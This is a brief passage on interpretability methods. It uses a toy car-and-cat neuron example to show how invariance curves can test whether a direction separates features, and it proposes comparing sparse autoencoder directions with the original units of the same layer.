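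The paths could also test whether a direction separates features, without relying on how similar the images that activate it most are. Suppose a second unit responds only to cats and computes max(0, b·x). Subtracting 0.9 times its response from the car-and-cat unit's response removes the peak at the cat but leaves the one at the car. The invariance curve then falls to zero at 90° instead of jumping to 0.90. If a sparse autoencoder separates features well, its directions should show fewer such jumps than the original units of the same layer.
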